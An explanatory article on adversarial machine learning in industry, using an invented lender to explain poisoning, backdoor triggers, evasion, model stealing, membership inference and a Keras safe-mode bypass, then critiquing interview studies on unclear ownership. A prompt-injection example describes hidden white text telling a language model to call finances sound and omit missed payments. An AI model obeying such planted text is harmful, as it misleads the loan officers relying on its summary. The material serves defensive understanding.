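# Why companies struggle to defend machine learning systems: unclear ownership, missing testing tools and vague threat models

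## What does it take to defend a machine learning system?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer derives rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them by hand. The result is a model, a set of numbers called parameters that turns an input such as an email, a photograph or a loan application into an output such as a label or a score. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on these models and defences against them. Researchers showed as early as 2004 how to slip spam past machine learning filters, and in 2006 how to corrupt the training of a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and mid-2024.

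Companies have made little use of all this. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a Microsoft study of the same title, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to protect their models. Whether companies should have done more depends on what defending a model involves, which is easiest to see by looking at one model.

Suppose a lender has records of 200,000 past loans (the lender and all its numbers are invented). Each record contains twenty facts about the borrower, such as income, existing debts and years in the current job, and a label of "repaid" or "defaulted". The lender uses these records to train a model that estimates an applicant's chance of repaying as a score between 0 and 1. The lender's clients are brokers, who have accounts, submit applications over the internet and receive a score within a second. Applicants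 who score above 0.7 get the loan. The lender also rents a language model from an outside supplier to read the letters and bank statements that applicants upload and write a short summary for a loan officer.

### Where the attacks enter

Some of the lender's 200,000 training records come from brokers, who report how their customers' loans turned out, and a broker could report defaults as repayments. This would be a poisoning attack, in which someone changes training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. If the broker falsifies many records indiscriminately, the whole model gets worse, and the lender will probably notice the drop in accuracy in routine tests. If he falsifies only records that resemble his own customers, such as self-employed roofers in one town, overall accuracy hardly changes. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".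 They also concede that poisoning is hard to carry out in practice, since the attacker needs some control over the training. The documented cases, including Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Google's Gmail spam filter, involved models that kept updating on whatever users sent them. A lender that retrains every month on brokers' reports is in much the same position.

A backdoor is a hidden pattern, planted in a model, that triggers an output the attacker chose. For example, the broker could slip in a few hundred records in which the monthly rent ends in 13 cents, all marked as repaid. The model learns the association during training, and months later any application with rent ending in 13 cents scores high. The model behaves normally on all other applications, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. This attack requires access to both the training data and the inputs. A backdoor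 can also come inside a model that somebody else trained, so the lender's rented language model could contain one. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which such backdoors survived the customer's own further training.

After a model is released, its parameters are fixed and the attacker works on the inputs. A broker has a loan applicant who scores 0.66. He changes the stated purpose from debt consolidation to home improvement and the term from four years to five, and the score rises to 0.71, although the applicant is no more likely to repay. This is an evasion attack, which changes an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer, and the changed application is an adversarial example. If the broker knows the model's internals (a white-box attack), he can calculate how each field affects the score. Otherwise (a black-box attack), he has to try changes and watch the score, and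 recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A loan form leaves less room for changes than a photograph does, since several fields have to agree with the applicant's documents. Real attackers can also use cruder methods than those in the research literature. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had relied on simple tricks such as cropping and blurring.

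The broker might want the model itself. Model stealing means copying a model's behaviour by sending it queries and recording its answers, and for simple models it takes only school algebra. Say the lender uses logistic regression, a common choice in credit scoring. The score $p$ then satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{20}x_{20}$$

where the $x$'s are the twenty facts on the form and $b$ and the $w$'s are the parameters. That makes 21 unknowns. Each query gives one equation, so 21 suitably varied applications are enough to solve for everything, provided the lender returns the score with enough decimal places. Larger models resist this better; exact copying is impossible in general, and the thief settles for a model that performs about as well. Even a rough copy changes the broker's position. He can now search for adversarial examples at home, without sending the lender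 a single odd-looking query, and submit only the finished application.

Membership inference means using a model's outputs to work out whether a given record was in its training data. For example, a divorce lawyer might want to know whether a client's husband ever borrowed from this lender, and have a friendly broker type in the husband's details. Models tend to fit the records they were trained on more closely than new ones. The loss is the standard measure of misfit. For a loan that the borrower repaid, it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the model's score for repayment. A score of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, while 0.80, which a similar stranger might get, gives 0.22. The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training data whenever its loss falls below a set threshold. A correct guess about the husband is embarrassing at worst, but if a model was trained on patients with a rare disease,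 a correct guess reveals that a person has the disease.

An applicant can also attack the language model by uploading a letter that contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to summarize his finances as sound and omit two missed payments. The loan officer sees a favorable summary and has no reason to open the file. This is prompt injection, text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. It works because these models take in instructions and documents as one stream of text.

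### What ordinary security leaves open

None of the attackers described so far broke into a system. The brokers had accounts, and the applicant used the upload button. A password establishes who is sending an application, not whether the application is honest. Firewalls block traffic that comes from the wrong place or has the wrong format, but an adversarial example arrives as a correctly completed form from a paying client. Patches fix faults in code, but here the code may have none. The weakness is in the model's parameters, and no engineer can identify which one is wrong. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical kind because they go through the interfaces that a system offers for normal use.

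A lender that uses machine learning still needs ordinary security such as passwords, because someone who breaks into its servers can copy the model or rewrite the training data without a more elaborate attack.

### What the defences cost

In adversarial training the data scientist attacks the model while training it and puts the successful adversarial examples back into the training data with their correct labels. As a formula:

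$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum is the attack, a search through the allowed changes $\Delta$ for the one that raises the loss $L$ the most. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the parameters $\theta$ against that attack. If the search takes ten steps, each round of training needs roughly eleven passes through the model instead of one. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually falls as well, so the lender would refuse more good borrowers and grant more bad loans even if nobody ever attacked.

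A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing, the best-known kind, adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. One can then prove that no change to the input below a certain size would alter that answer. This defence again reduces accuracy somewhat and takes perhaps a thousand model runs for each application, and the proof covers only some inputs. "Size" here also means numerical distance, so the lender has to decide for itself whether 500 euros of extra income is a smaller change than one more credit card.

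Differential privacy protects the people in the training data. The training procedure $M$ adds noise so that, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single record and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$, including one person's record can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, which limits how well membership inference can work. A small $\varepsilon$ requires a lot of noise, which reduces accuracy, so organisations often choose large values. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, which formally allows a factor of about 330 million. The real protection may be much better, because the analysis assumes the worst case, but it is hard to say how much better. Vassilev and colleagues recommend attacking the finished model to find out. Differential privacy gives no guarantee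 against model stealing.

Filters and query limits are cheaper. The lender can screen its training records for oddities, though this works better against heavy poisoning than against a broker who poisons them gradually. It can also return only "approve" or "decline" and withhold the score. That prevents an attacker from stealing the model by solving 21 equations, but slower methods work from decisions alone, and honest brokers who liked having the score will be annoyed. Filters against prompt injection are often language models too, so each document requires an extra model run, and attackers have fooled these filters as well. A cap of 200 applications a day makes a thousand-query search take five days, but a broker with five accounts can still finish in one. The lender's biggest client is also the one most likely to reach the cap first.

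Many of the less resource-intensive defences have a poor record. They are heuristic, and their inventors published them after seeing known attacks fail. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) summarises how such defences failed against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design their attacks around it. One pair of researchers got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another team broke thirteen published defences. Adversarial training has lasted better than most. But no proof of security exists for the learning algorithms in wide use, whereas cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. A company may therefore have to replace a defence within a year of installing it. For language models, it is often more sensible to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the damage they can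 do. For example, the lender's model can write a summary but should have no power to approve a loan.

### Which attacker, and whose job

No company can buy every defense, and which ones are worth buying depends on the attacker. A threat model states who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can change. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and adds that access in practice comes in levels, since employees and clients can reach things that outsiders cannot. The lender's threat model might describe a broker who earns a commission on each approved loan and wants bad applications to pass (goal). He knows the fields on the form but not the model's parameters (knowledge), can alter what the form says but not the training labels (capability),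 and has one ordinary client account (access). Query limits and hidden scores make sense against him. If the attacker is instead a contractor who types loan outcomes into the database, neither measure helps, and the lender should check where its labels come from.

Several people would have to act to defend the lender's system. A data engineer collects and cleans the loan records and is best placed to catch poisoned ones. A data scientist chooses the type of model, trains it and could add adversarial training or differential privacy. The security team protects the lender's computers, networks and data, and can limit queries and monitor traffic, though its members may never have trained a model. The product manager, who also has a launch date to meet, decides whether brokers see the full score and how much accuracy the lender will give up for safety. Only the outside supplier can retrain the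 language model. An owner here means the person or team with the duty, authority and budget to secure a model, and this division of labour does not create one.

Software companies have faced a similar problem before. In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web server software because of an error that Siva Kumar and colleagues trace to a single line of code. The following January Bill Gates sent the staff a memo that put security first, as Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) recounts, and the company stopped developing new software for two months while security experts and developers fixed known bugs together. This led to the Security Development Lifecycle, which builds security steps into each stage of making software. Under the process described by Lipner and Howard (2005) in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, the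 product team gets a security adviser at the outset and writes threat models during design. While coding, it uses tools that scan for errors and feed the program malformed inputs. More review and testing follow, and a separate central team carries out a Final Security Review before release. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's database software, according to Siva Kumar and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, though a before-and-after count cannot show how much of the fall was due to the process. Microsoft has since added material on machine learning, and Microsoft (2026) describes the lifecycle as still expanding to cover security concerns specific to AI.

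Securing ordinary software routinely involves a responsible team, attack testing before release and a written threat model. Machine learning models are often released without any of these. Mink and colleagues found all three gaps when they interviewed data scientists and data engineers about why companies leave models undefended. It was unclear who was responsible for securing the model, hardly anyone had tried attacking it before release, and some of the people who built it had the wrong attacker in mind or could not say which one they feared.

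## What did the 2020 interviews with 28 organisations find?

In 2020, three years before Mink and colleagues interviewed individual practitioners, Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations how they protected their machine learning systems from attack. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2020 study as the first work in this direction. People still cite its numbers, often making stronger claims than the interviews can support.

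Eighteen of the 28 organisations had more than 1,000 employees and ten were small or medium-sized, but none was a startup. The researchers classed 22 as working in security-sensitive fields: cybersecurity, healthcare, government, banking and consulting. The other six worked in social media analytics, publishing, agriculture, urban planning, food processing and translation. Most had their headquarters in the United States or Europe. All had fairly mature machine learning projects and knew the Security Development Lifecycle, though the large organisations followed it more formally.

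The researchers wanted to interview two people at each organisation: the developer in charge of building models and the security person responsible for the infrastructure. Depending on the organisation's size, these two worked in different teams, worked in the same team, or were the same person. Sixteen organisations built their models with frameworks such as TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras, libraries of ready-made code for training models. Ten bought machine learning as a service from a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Only two built their systems from scratch, so nearly all the organisations depended on code or models from outside.

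### What the organisations answered

All 28 organisations said that AI security was important to their business. Six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. Five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Three government organisations did not satisfactorily answer the question about tools. Of the other 25, 22 said they lacked the right tools and were looking for guidance.

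Many of the organisations were busy with ordinary attacks. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and thought that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Others had no clear idea of the threats they faced. One respondent called attacks on traditional software "a known unknown" and attacks on models an "unknown unknown". A bank wanted to protect the client and employee information in its models but had no plan for doing so. Security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to attacks on models. A machine learning engineer assumed that somebody could fool any system, and wanted to know how it would fail and what the worst outcome would be.

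Many of the security analysts also believed that the popular frameworks were already secure against adversarial attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that the analysts were reasoning from ordinary software, where a library from Google or Facebook has usually been through a lot of security testing. But a framework only provides the tools for training a model. Even if Google fixed every bug in TensorFlow, the lender from the previous section could still use it to train a credit model that a broker can fool, because the model's parameters are learned from the lender's own data. At the time, TensorFlow was the only one of the three frameworks with consolidated security guidance, which covered traditional attacks and linked to tools for adversarial testing.

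Customers of cloud services had similar expectations of their suppliers. One respondent, who bought machine learning as a service, expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. This is more reasonable, since often only the provider can retrain a rented model. But the expectation alone does not oblige the provider to supply them, and Siva Kumar and colleagues do not report whether any of the ten customers had asked what their provider tested.

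### The attack they feared most

The interviewers went through a list of eleven attacks and asked respondents to pick the one that would affect their organisation most. The list matches the one that Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) drew up at Microsoft and Harvard for *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers, lawyers and policymakers.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Votes |
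|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data | 10 |
| Model stealing | Copies the model through queries | 6 |
| Model inversion | Recovers private features of the training data through queries | 4 |
| Backdoored model | Plants a hidden trigger while training the model for a customer | 4 |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | Alters an input to get a wrong answer | 2 |
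| Reprogramming | Makes the model do a job its builders did not intend | 0 |
| Physical adversarial examples | Fools the model with a real object, such as printed glasses | 0 |
| Malicious provider | Recovers a customer's training data from the customer's model | 0 |
| Supply chain attack | Tampers with a model that others download | 0 |
| Software dependencies | Exploits an ordinary bug in code that the system relies on | 0 |

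Siva Kumar and colleagues think poisoning may have come first because of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in 2016. A financial technology company that used models to recommend products mentioned Tay by name. Because each organisation had a single vote, one famous incident could have shifted many votes. Respondents found physical adversarial examples interesting, but nobody chose them, which the researchers suggest was because the organisations had no cars or drones.

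The votes don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that organisations cared most about attacks that could breach privacy. Model inversion and membership inference, which can expose private data, together received seven votes, while poisoning received ten. Adding model stealing brings the total to 13, but the theft of a proprietary algorithm threatens a trade secret, which the researchers treat as a separate concern.

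The lack of votes for supply chain attacks is also less informative than it looks. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* describes backdoors and supply chain attacks as closely related. In a backdoor attack, an outside party trains a model for the customer and hides a trigger in it, while in a supply chain attack, somebody tampers with a model in a public collection before the customer downloads it. A respondent worried about models from outside could have picked either, and four picked the backdoor. Some of them might well have chosen the supply chain too if they had been given a second vote.

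The votes also don't show how much the organisations worried about attacks on models, since every option on the list was such an attack. Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners an open question about their most pressing security challenges before naming any attack. Poisoning was again the most common answer among attacks on models, with seven mentions, followed by evasion with three and model stealing with one. Conventional security problems such as access control came up 35 times.

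### Twelve gaps

More than half of the 2020 paper covers what developers and security analysts could do for ordinary software but not yet for machine learning models. Siva Kumar and colleagues went through the Security Development Lifecycle and found twelve such gaps.

| Stage | Gap for machine learning | Counterpart in ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Repository of attacks | ATT&CK, a searchable catalogue of attackers' techniques run by the non-profit MITRE |
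| Development | Secure coding practices | Written rules for languages such as Python and C that help programmers avoid known errors |
| Development | Static and dynamic analysis | Tools that search code for flaws without running it (static) or while running it (dynamic) |
| Development | Auditing and logging | Records of events, such as a program starting, that go to a central security system |
| Development | Detection and monitoring | Detection rules in a shared format, so that one analyst's rule works for others |
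| Deployment | Automated security tools | Checks that run whenever a developer submits code |
| Deployment | Red teaming | An independent team that attacks the system by any means possible |
| Deployment | Transparency centres | Secure sites where companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei let visitors inspect source code |
| Under attack | Tracking and scoring vulnerabilities | A public register that numbers each vulnerability, with a severity score out of 10 |
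| Under attack | Incident response | Set steps for finding the affected machines and isolating them |
| Under attack | Forensics | Examination of an isolated machine to find the cause and, if possible, the culprit |
| Under attack | Remediation | Patches, which Microsoft and others release on a regular Tuesday |

Some of these gaps looked fairly easy to close. Building a repository of attacks was mostly a matter of collecting them, and Microsoft and MITRE released a first version for machine learning in October 2020. For logging, the researchers recommended that a company run the attacks it considers harmful against its own system and check that each one is logged. Tools for dynamic testing already existed, but the researchers wanted them to also cover model stealing, model inversion and membership inference.

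Coding rules are harder to write because nobody could say which way of training a model was safe. Siva Kumar and colleagues answer that people also accept imperfect solutions in ordinary security. For example, a certain outdated random number function should not be used to protect shared secrets, but it is good enough for numbering the processes on a computer. Guidance for machine learning could likewise depend on how much damage a failure would do. The lender might then accept a weakly defended model for sorting its post but not for approving loans.

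The researchers assess the risk of an attack by its impact on the business and its likelihood. Developers can estimate the impact by writing a threat model, but estimating the likelihood requires red teaming, in which someone independent tries the attack. The US government required red teaming for software it bought, though the researchers could name only Facebook as having a red team for machine learning.

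Machine learning systems differ most from ordinary software once an attack has begun. If ransomware infects a computer, the security team looks for other machines connected to it and takes the infected one off the network. A model's output often feeds into other systems, so switching the model off can break systems that the attacker never touched. Investigators also don't know what evidence to collect. It might be in the model file, the training data, the queries or the hardware, and a customer of a cloud service may have access to only some of these.

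Repairing a model after an attack is also hard. Microsoft responded to the attack on its chatbot Tay by suspending it, but a company can't do that with a model already installed on millions of phones. It can retrain the model, but then it has to show that the new one works as well as the old one and doesn't have the same weakness. The researchers doubted that anyone knew how to show this, because an adversarial example made for one model often works on another.

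The twelve gaps come mostly from the researchers' own analysis. The only interview figure in that half of the paper is that five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of the subject. The method also limits the findings, because a comparison with an existing process turns up missing tools and procedures, and all twelve gaps are of this kind. That process, the Security Development Lifecycle, assumes that a product team is responsible for its product. The researchers interviewed a developer in charge of building models and a security person in charge of infrastructure, but they did not list as a gap that neither job description includes the security of the model.

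### Figures that disagree

Siva Kumar and colleagues write in their introduction that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools, but in their findings the number is 22 of 25. They may have added the three government organisations that gave no proper answer to the 22 that said they lacked the tools, or they may have mistaken the number of answers for the number of negative answers. The percentages are almost the same, at 89% and 88%. But if those three organisations did have the right tools, the true figure would be 22 of 28, or 79%.

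The table for this finding is headed "Do you secure your ML systems today" and shows three organisations answering yes and 22 no, but the text reports that the same 22 said they lack the right tools. A company without the right tools can still take some protective measures, such as limiting the number of queries. The paper doesn't include the interviewers' wording, so readers can't tell which of the two claims the respondents agreed to.

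The votes for the most feared attack add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations had one vote. The table of industries also adds up to 29, with 23 organisations in security-sensitive fields instead of 22. The tables on size and on how organisations built their models add up to 28. Perhaps the researchers added or dropped an organisation late and did not update every table. An organisation that belonged to two industries would explain the industry total but not the vote total. Siva Kumar and colleagues also quote a large retailer, although no retailer appears among the industries. The reference number for the list of attacks is off by one and leads to a different paper.

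These errors don't change the main result. Taking away one vote leaves poisoning at least three votes ahead of model stealing, though it could put membership inference level with adversarial examples. The errors suggest that nobody checked the figures closely, even though the paper was peer reviewed before the researchers presented it at IEEE's *3rd Deep Learning and Security Workshop* in May 2020. They posted a third version of their preprint in March 2021. That version still has both 25 of 28 and 22 of 25, and both tables still add up to 29.

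### How much weight the interviews can bear

The workshop allowed six pages plus one for references, and the bibliographic database dblp lists the paper at seven. It had twelve gaps to cover, which left about two pages for the interviews. Siva Kumar and colleagues do not explain how they recruited the organisations, what they asked, or how they combined two people's answers into one per organisation, although a developer and a security analyst could easily disagree about whether a model is secure.

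The researchers also report no coding method. Coding means labelling each passage of an interview with categories, ideally by two people who work separately and then compare results. For *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), coders went through the interviews repeatedly until they agreed well. Grosse and colleagues had two coders go through the written answers to their questionnaire in four rounds, and published the agreement for each question. For the reasons people gave for or against worrying about an attack, agreement ranged from 0.53 to 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so even careful coders read a fair number of answers differently. The missing method matters little for a yes-or-no question about tools, but much more for the claim that "many" security analysts trusted the frameworks, which comes without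 a number and depends entirely on how the researchers understood the conversations.

Microsoft had an interest in the result. It had created the Security Development Lifecycle, which the researchers wanted to extend, and it sold one of the cloud services that respondents used. Microsoft had already added threat models for machine learning to its own development process, according to *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*. In October 2020, its announcement *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* used the figure of 25 out of 28 to introduce the new repository of attacks. The announcement presented the analyst's remark about a futuristic threat as something that security analysts "generally believe". The workshop required anonymous submissions, so the reviewers were not supposed to know who the researchers worked for.

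On the other hand, the paper is not especially flattering to Microsoft, whose chatbot is the best-known victim in it. Few university researchers could have persuaded banks and government bodies to discuss their weaknesses. Respondents may have exaggerated their needs in the hope of getting help, or played down their ignorance in front of a major supplier. There is no way to tell which was more common.

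Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity companies, and all had experience with machine learning. If they were unprepared, a company outside security that is building its first model is unlikely to be doing better. But organisations that agree to an interview about attacks on models may already be worried about them, and security companies are more likely than most to notice which tools they lack. Siva Kumar and colleagues warn that the 28 organisations may not represent all of industry, noting that the sample lacks startups and that a large share of it comes from security-sensitive fields.

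Interviews on this scale are good for finding out which problems exist, but much worse for measuring how common they are. If one organisation in ten holds some mistaken belief, the chance of finding it among 28 organisations picked at random is $1-0.9^{28}$, or about 95%. But even in a random sample, finding that 22 out of 25 organisations lack the right tools would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 70% to 96%. This sample was not random, so the real uncertainty is larger by an amount that can't be calculated.

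People who cite the study often treat it as a measurement anyway. In his talk *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021), Anderson, a Microsoft engineer whom the paper thanks, cites a recent survey in which "almost 90% of corporations and government entities" were not equipped to protect their models. He does not name the survey, but the figure fits this one. The Global Risk Institute, which studies risk in the finance industry, reports that 25 of the 28 firms had no protections at all. The study's table comes close to supporting that for 22 of them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites the study as finding that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. That version comes from the 2020 paper's conclusion, which describes most engineers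 and incident responders as unequipped, although Siva Kumar and colleagues had counted organisations, not people.

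## Why is nobody clearly responsible for model security?

When ordinary software fails, the cause is usually code that one team wrote, and that team fixes it. But an attack on a model can start in one team's work and cause damage in another's months later.

One of the records that the broker planted to create the backdoor in the lender's model describes a self-employed roofer who pays 640.13 euros in monthly rent. He stopped repaying another bank's loan after five months, but the broker reports that he repaid it in full. Overnight, a data engineer's program loads the record with a few thousand others and checks that every field is filled in and that the amounts are plausible. The record passes because everything in it is true except the label. To discover that the label is false, the engineer would have to look the roofer up at a credit bureau, which nobody has asked the engineer to do.

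The data scientist then gets a table with 200,000 rows and no column showing which came from brokers. She sets aside a random fifth of the rows for testing and trains the model on the rest. If the broker planted 300 records, about 60 of them end up in the test set. The model has learned that 13 cents means "repaid", so its predictions match the labels on those 60, and the backdoor very slightly improves the test result.

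In June the broker submits an application for a customer with almost no income and enters the rent as 715.13. The application scores 0.93. The security team's logs record a client with a valid password submitting a normal number of applications. The customer stops paying the following winter, and the collections department files the loan with the other bad debts.

Mink and colleagues describe the same pattern in general terms. This kind of backdoor enters while a company collects data. The company has to stop it then or while developing the model, but the effect appears only once the model is in use.

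| Team | Usual duty | What it sees of the attack | Why the defence looks like someone else's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineers | Deliver complete records on time | A well-formed record | They don't know what the model will learn from it |
| Data scientists | Train an accurate model | A good test result | The data came from colleagues who presumably checked it |
| Security team | Protect computers, networks and accounts | A client with a valid password | Nobody broke in, and other people built the model |
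| Product manager | Launch a product that brokers like | A fast, popular scoring service | The company has a security team |
| Collections | Recover unpaid loans | One more default | Some borrowers always default |

Each of these assumptions is reasonable, but together they mean that nobody checks the record. The data engineer could mark the brokers' records, and the data scientist could train the model with and without them, then look at the cases where the scores differ most. This check might take two days, but neither of them can do it alone, and each would have to explain to a manager why they were spending time on what looks like another department's problem.

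### What the people who build models think

The most detailed evidence on whether real companies resemble this lender comes from Mink and colleagues, who interviewed 21 ML practitioners. They recruited on Upwork, a freelancing website, and offered $89 for a 90-minute interview. The job offer did not mention security or privacy, so people who worried about attacks had no special reason to apply. The researchers invited 23 people but dropped two who lacked the required experience. Eleven of the rest were data scientists or analysts, and ten were engineers, including an intern. They had worked for one to fourteen years on such things as house prices, sales forecasts, automatic transcription and, in one case, classified military data.

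The interviews lasted 80 minutes on average. They began with the participant's training and current project, moved on to security in general, and only then covered attacks on models. This let the interviewers see whether anyone would raise security unprompted. Two researchers independently coded each transcript and settled their disagreements in a meeting. They did not calculate an agreement score because they wanted to discover which obstacles exist, not measure how common each one is.

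Only one participant reported a dedicated team for attacks on models. A data scientist who worked on summarising contracts said no particular person was responsible for security. Another, who made forecasts for a postal service, said nobody at the companies where they had worked cared about protecting models.

The participants who did name someone gave very different answers. An engineer in logistics considered it the security programmer's job and said, "It's not my problem, actually". An analyst in government finance left it to the security or IT staff, who by the analyst's account already maintained most of the models. A data scientist in real estate would have passed any bug to the web developers. A software engineer thought the company's owner would be responsible for a breach. Few of the people they named could defend a model alone. Web developers can limit how many queries a client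 sends, but they don't usually retrain models. A company's owner can assign the work but is unlikely to do it.

Some participants did more than their job required. The software engineer who pointed to the company's owner had removed private information from a dataset without being asked. Two others spoke of caring personally or having a code of honour. Several followed their companies' rules. Personal conscience helps, but people can only guard against dangers they have heard of, and nearly half of the participants had not known about adversarial machine learning before the interview. Someone who carefully deletes names from training data may not know that an outsider can still work out whose records were in it.

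Defending models is also rarely part of anyone's assigned work. Participants mostly learned and did what their projects required. Clients and managers often set those requirements, and participants doubted that they knew or cared about attacks on models. The only participant who recalled such attacks being part of an assigned task worked in military intelligence, where attacks were common. Even there, clients often hadn't asked for protection, and the team had to persuade its data providers that the danger was real. This participant was also the only one with colleagues who called themselves experts in both machine learning and cybersecurity, so the dedicated team was probably theirs.

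Clients can make security someone's duty if they know what to ask for. One engineer had taken security courses only to reassure big clients about data privacy. But in 2023 Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate that covered attacks on models, so clients had no standard qualification to demand.

### Teams that don't talk to each other

Poor communication between teams makes unclear duties a bigger problem. An engineer at a data science contractor told the interviewers, "We also don't know what other teams are doing", and several others described much the same thing. One data scientist usually had no part in gathering the data, and another did not know whether the data engineers took any security measures. A data engineer knew little about what the models required. Several participants considered their data safe because it was internal, but did not know whether anybody had protected it.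 The data scientist with the contracts simply received data from the client and trained on it.

The gap between model builders and security teams was at least as wide. A data scientist and manager in banking had never worked on a project with the security team and described the two groups as living in different worlds. Yet the manager relied on that team as the first line of defence against an attack on the models and was "not that concerned". Some participants did deal with security staff, who inspected their systems and tried to break into the infrastructure. These inspections protect the servers and the data on them, but a company that has passed one can easily assume that the model has been checked too.

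Participants said their companies brought people together through programming competitions and lunchtime talks where teams presented their work to each other, but nobody reported a session on attacks on models or a security team taking part. One engineer, whose company wanted its talks to cover a wide range of subjects, could not remember any about security. The same engineer regarded computer science and cybersecurity as completely separate fields.

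The study's choice of participants especially weakens its evidence about responsibility. The participants came from a freelancing site, and although their employment varied, someone on a three-month contract may not know who guards the client's models. Mink and colleagues also interviewed nobody from a security team. The bank's security staff may have studied the manager's models without mentioning it.

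Other evidence suggests that this isn't usually the case. In the 2020 interviews, which did include security staff, only six of the 28 organisations were ready to assign anyone to AI security. Mink and colleagues also note that some interviewees in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* passed the responsibility to others. Even if someone at a company is responsible, a data scientist who doesn't know who that is can't report a suspicious record to them.

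Mink and colleagues recommend that companies explicitly assign responsibility for the risk, ideally to a specialist in machine learning security. A company that can't afford one could at least have somebody on the security team who understands models. The researchers also suggest "champions", enthusiasts who promote security among their colleagues. Champions have worked in ordinary software development, but they may lack the knowledge or resources to build a defence. Developers who can rely on a designated expert, meanwhile, may stop regarding security as their own concern, according to earlier studies of software teams that Mink and colleagues cite. Some of the work still falls to people outside the security team, such as the data engineer who has to mark the brokers' records.

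### Leaving it to the supplier

A company can also leave security to an outside supplier. Some respondents in the 2020 interviews trusted their framework or cloud provider to handle it. One of Mink and colleagues' participants would have looked for a Python package with built-in protection. Another, who ran models on Google's cloud, would have looked there first.

A simple case, opening a model file, shows most clearly how much responsibility suppliers accept. Companies often download models that somebody else trained, and some file formats can carry program code as well as parameters. The code can run as soon as a user loads the file, so it might install spyware before the model makes any predictions. This attack targets the computer rather than the model's predictions, but it raises the same question of who was supposed to check the file.

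*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular frameworks and five hubs, which are websites or services for sharing models. It found that most dealt with the danger partially at best, often by shifting responsibility to the user. For example, the framework PyTorch recommends a setting that loads only a model's parameters. The user then has to get the code for the model's structure separately, and that code may also be malicious. The Skops library lists any components of a file that it doesn't recognise as safe and leaves the user to approve them. PyTorch Hub runs code from whichever public repository the user names, without scanning it.

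TensorFlow Hub has no documented scanning either and relies on TensorFlow's standard file format for safety, but TensorFlow's developers warn that this format is insecure for models from untrusted sources. That leaves users to judge whether a model is safe, though they may have chosen a well-known hub to avoid having to do so.

Keras, another framework, has a "safe mode" setting that blocks a well-known way of hiding code in a model file. Digregorio and colleagues found three ways around it. One required only that the user load a file in Keras's older format. Keras then ignored the setting without warning and ran the hidden code.

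The researchers reported this to the Google team that handles security problems in the company's open-source software. The team declined to fix it, saying it no longer considered safe mode reliable enough to serve as a security boundary and conceding that the setting had "maybe a poor name". It added that it did not speak for the Keras developers, who might disagree. When the researchers contacted those developers directly, they accepted the report and extended safe mode to the old format. Until then, a customer who relied on safe mode would have been depending on a setting that Google's own security team did not trust as a security boundary.

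Hugging Face, a hub with more than two million models, was the only one of the five with documented scanning. It runs several scanners on each uploaded file and displays the most severe verdict. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded malicious files to test the scanners, several weeks after the weaknesses had become public. Two files in Skops, a format Hugging Face itself had introduced, received the label "Safe". None of the scanners supported the format, but one returned "No issue" and another "not a model", which the system treated as a clean result.

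To find out how such labels affect users, the researchers ran a survey without telling participants that it was about security. Sixty-two people completed it, and the analysis covers the 53 who had loaded or shared models before, including nine security specialists. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running short pieces of code that load somebody else's model. For Keras, average comfort rose from 4.5 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on. The number worried about hidden code fell from 44 to 8, and four of those eight were security specialists. PyTorch's "weights_only" setting, whose name doesn't mention safety, raised average comfort from 5.9 to 7.0 and reduced the number of worried participants from 28 to 13. Of the 53 participants, 39 said that using a hub such as Hugging Face would make them more comfortable.

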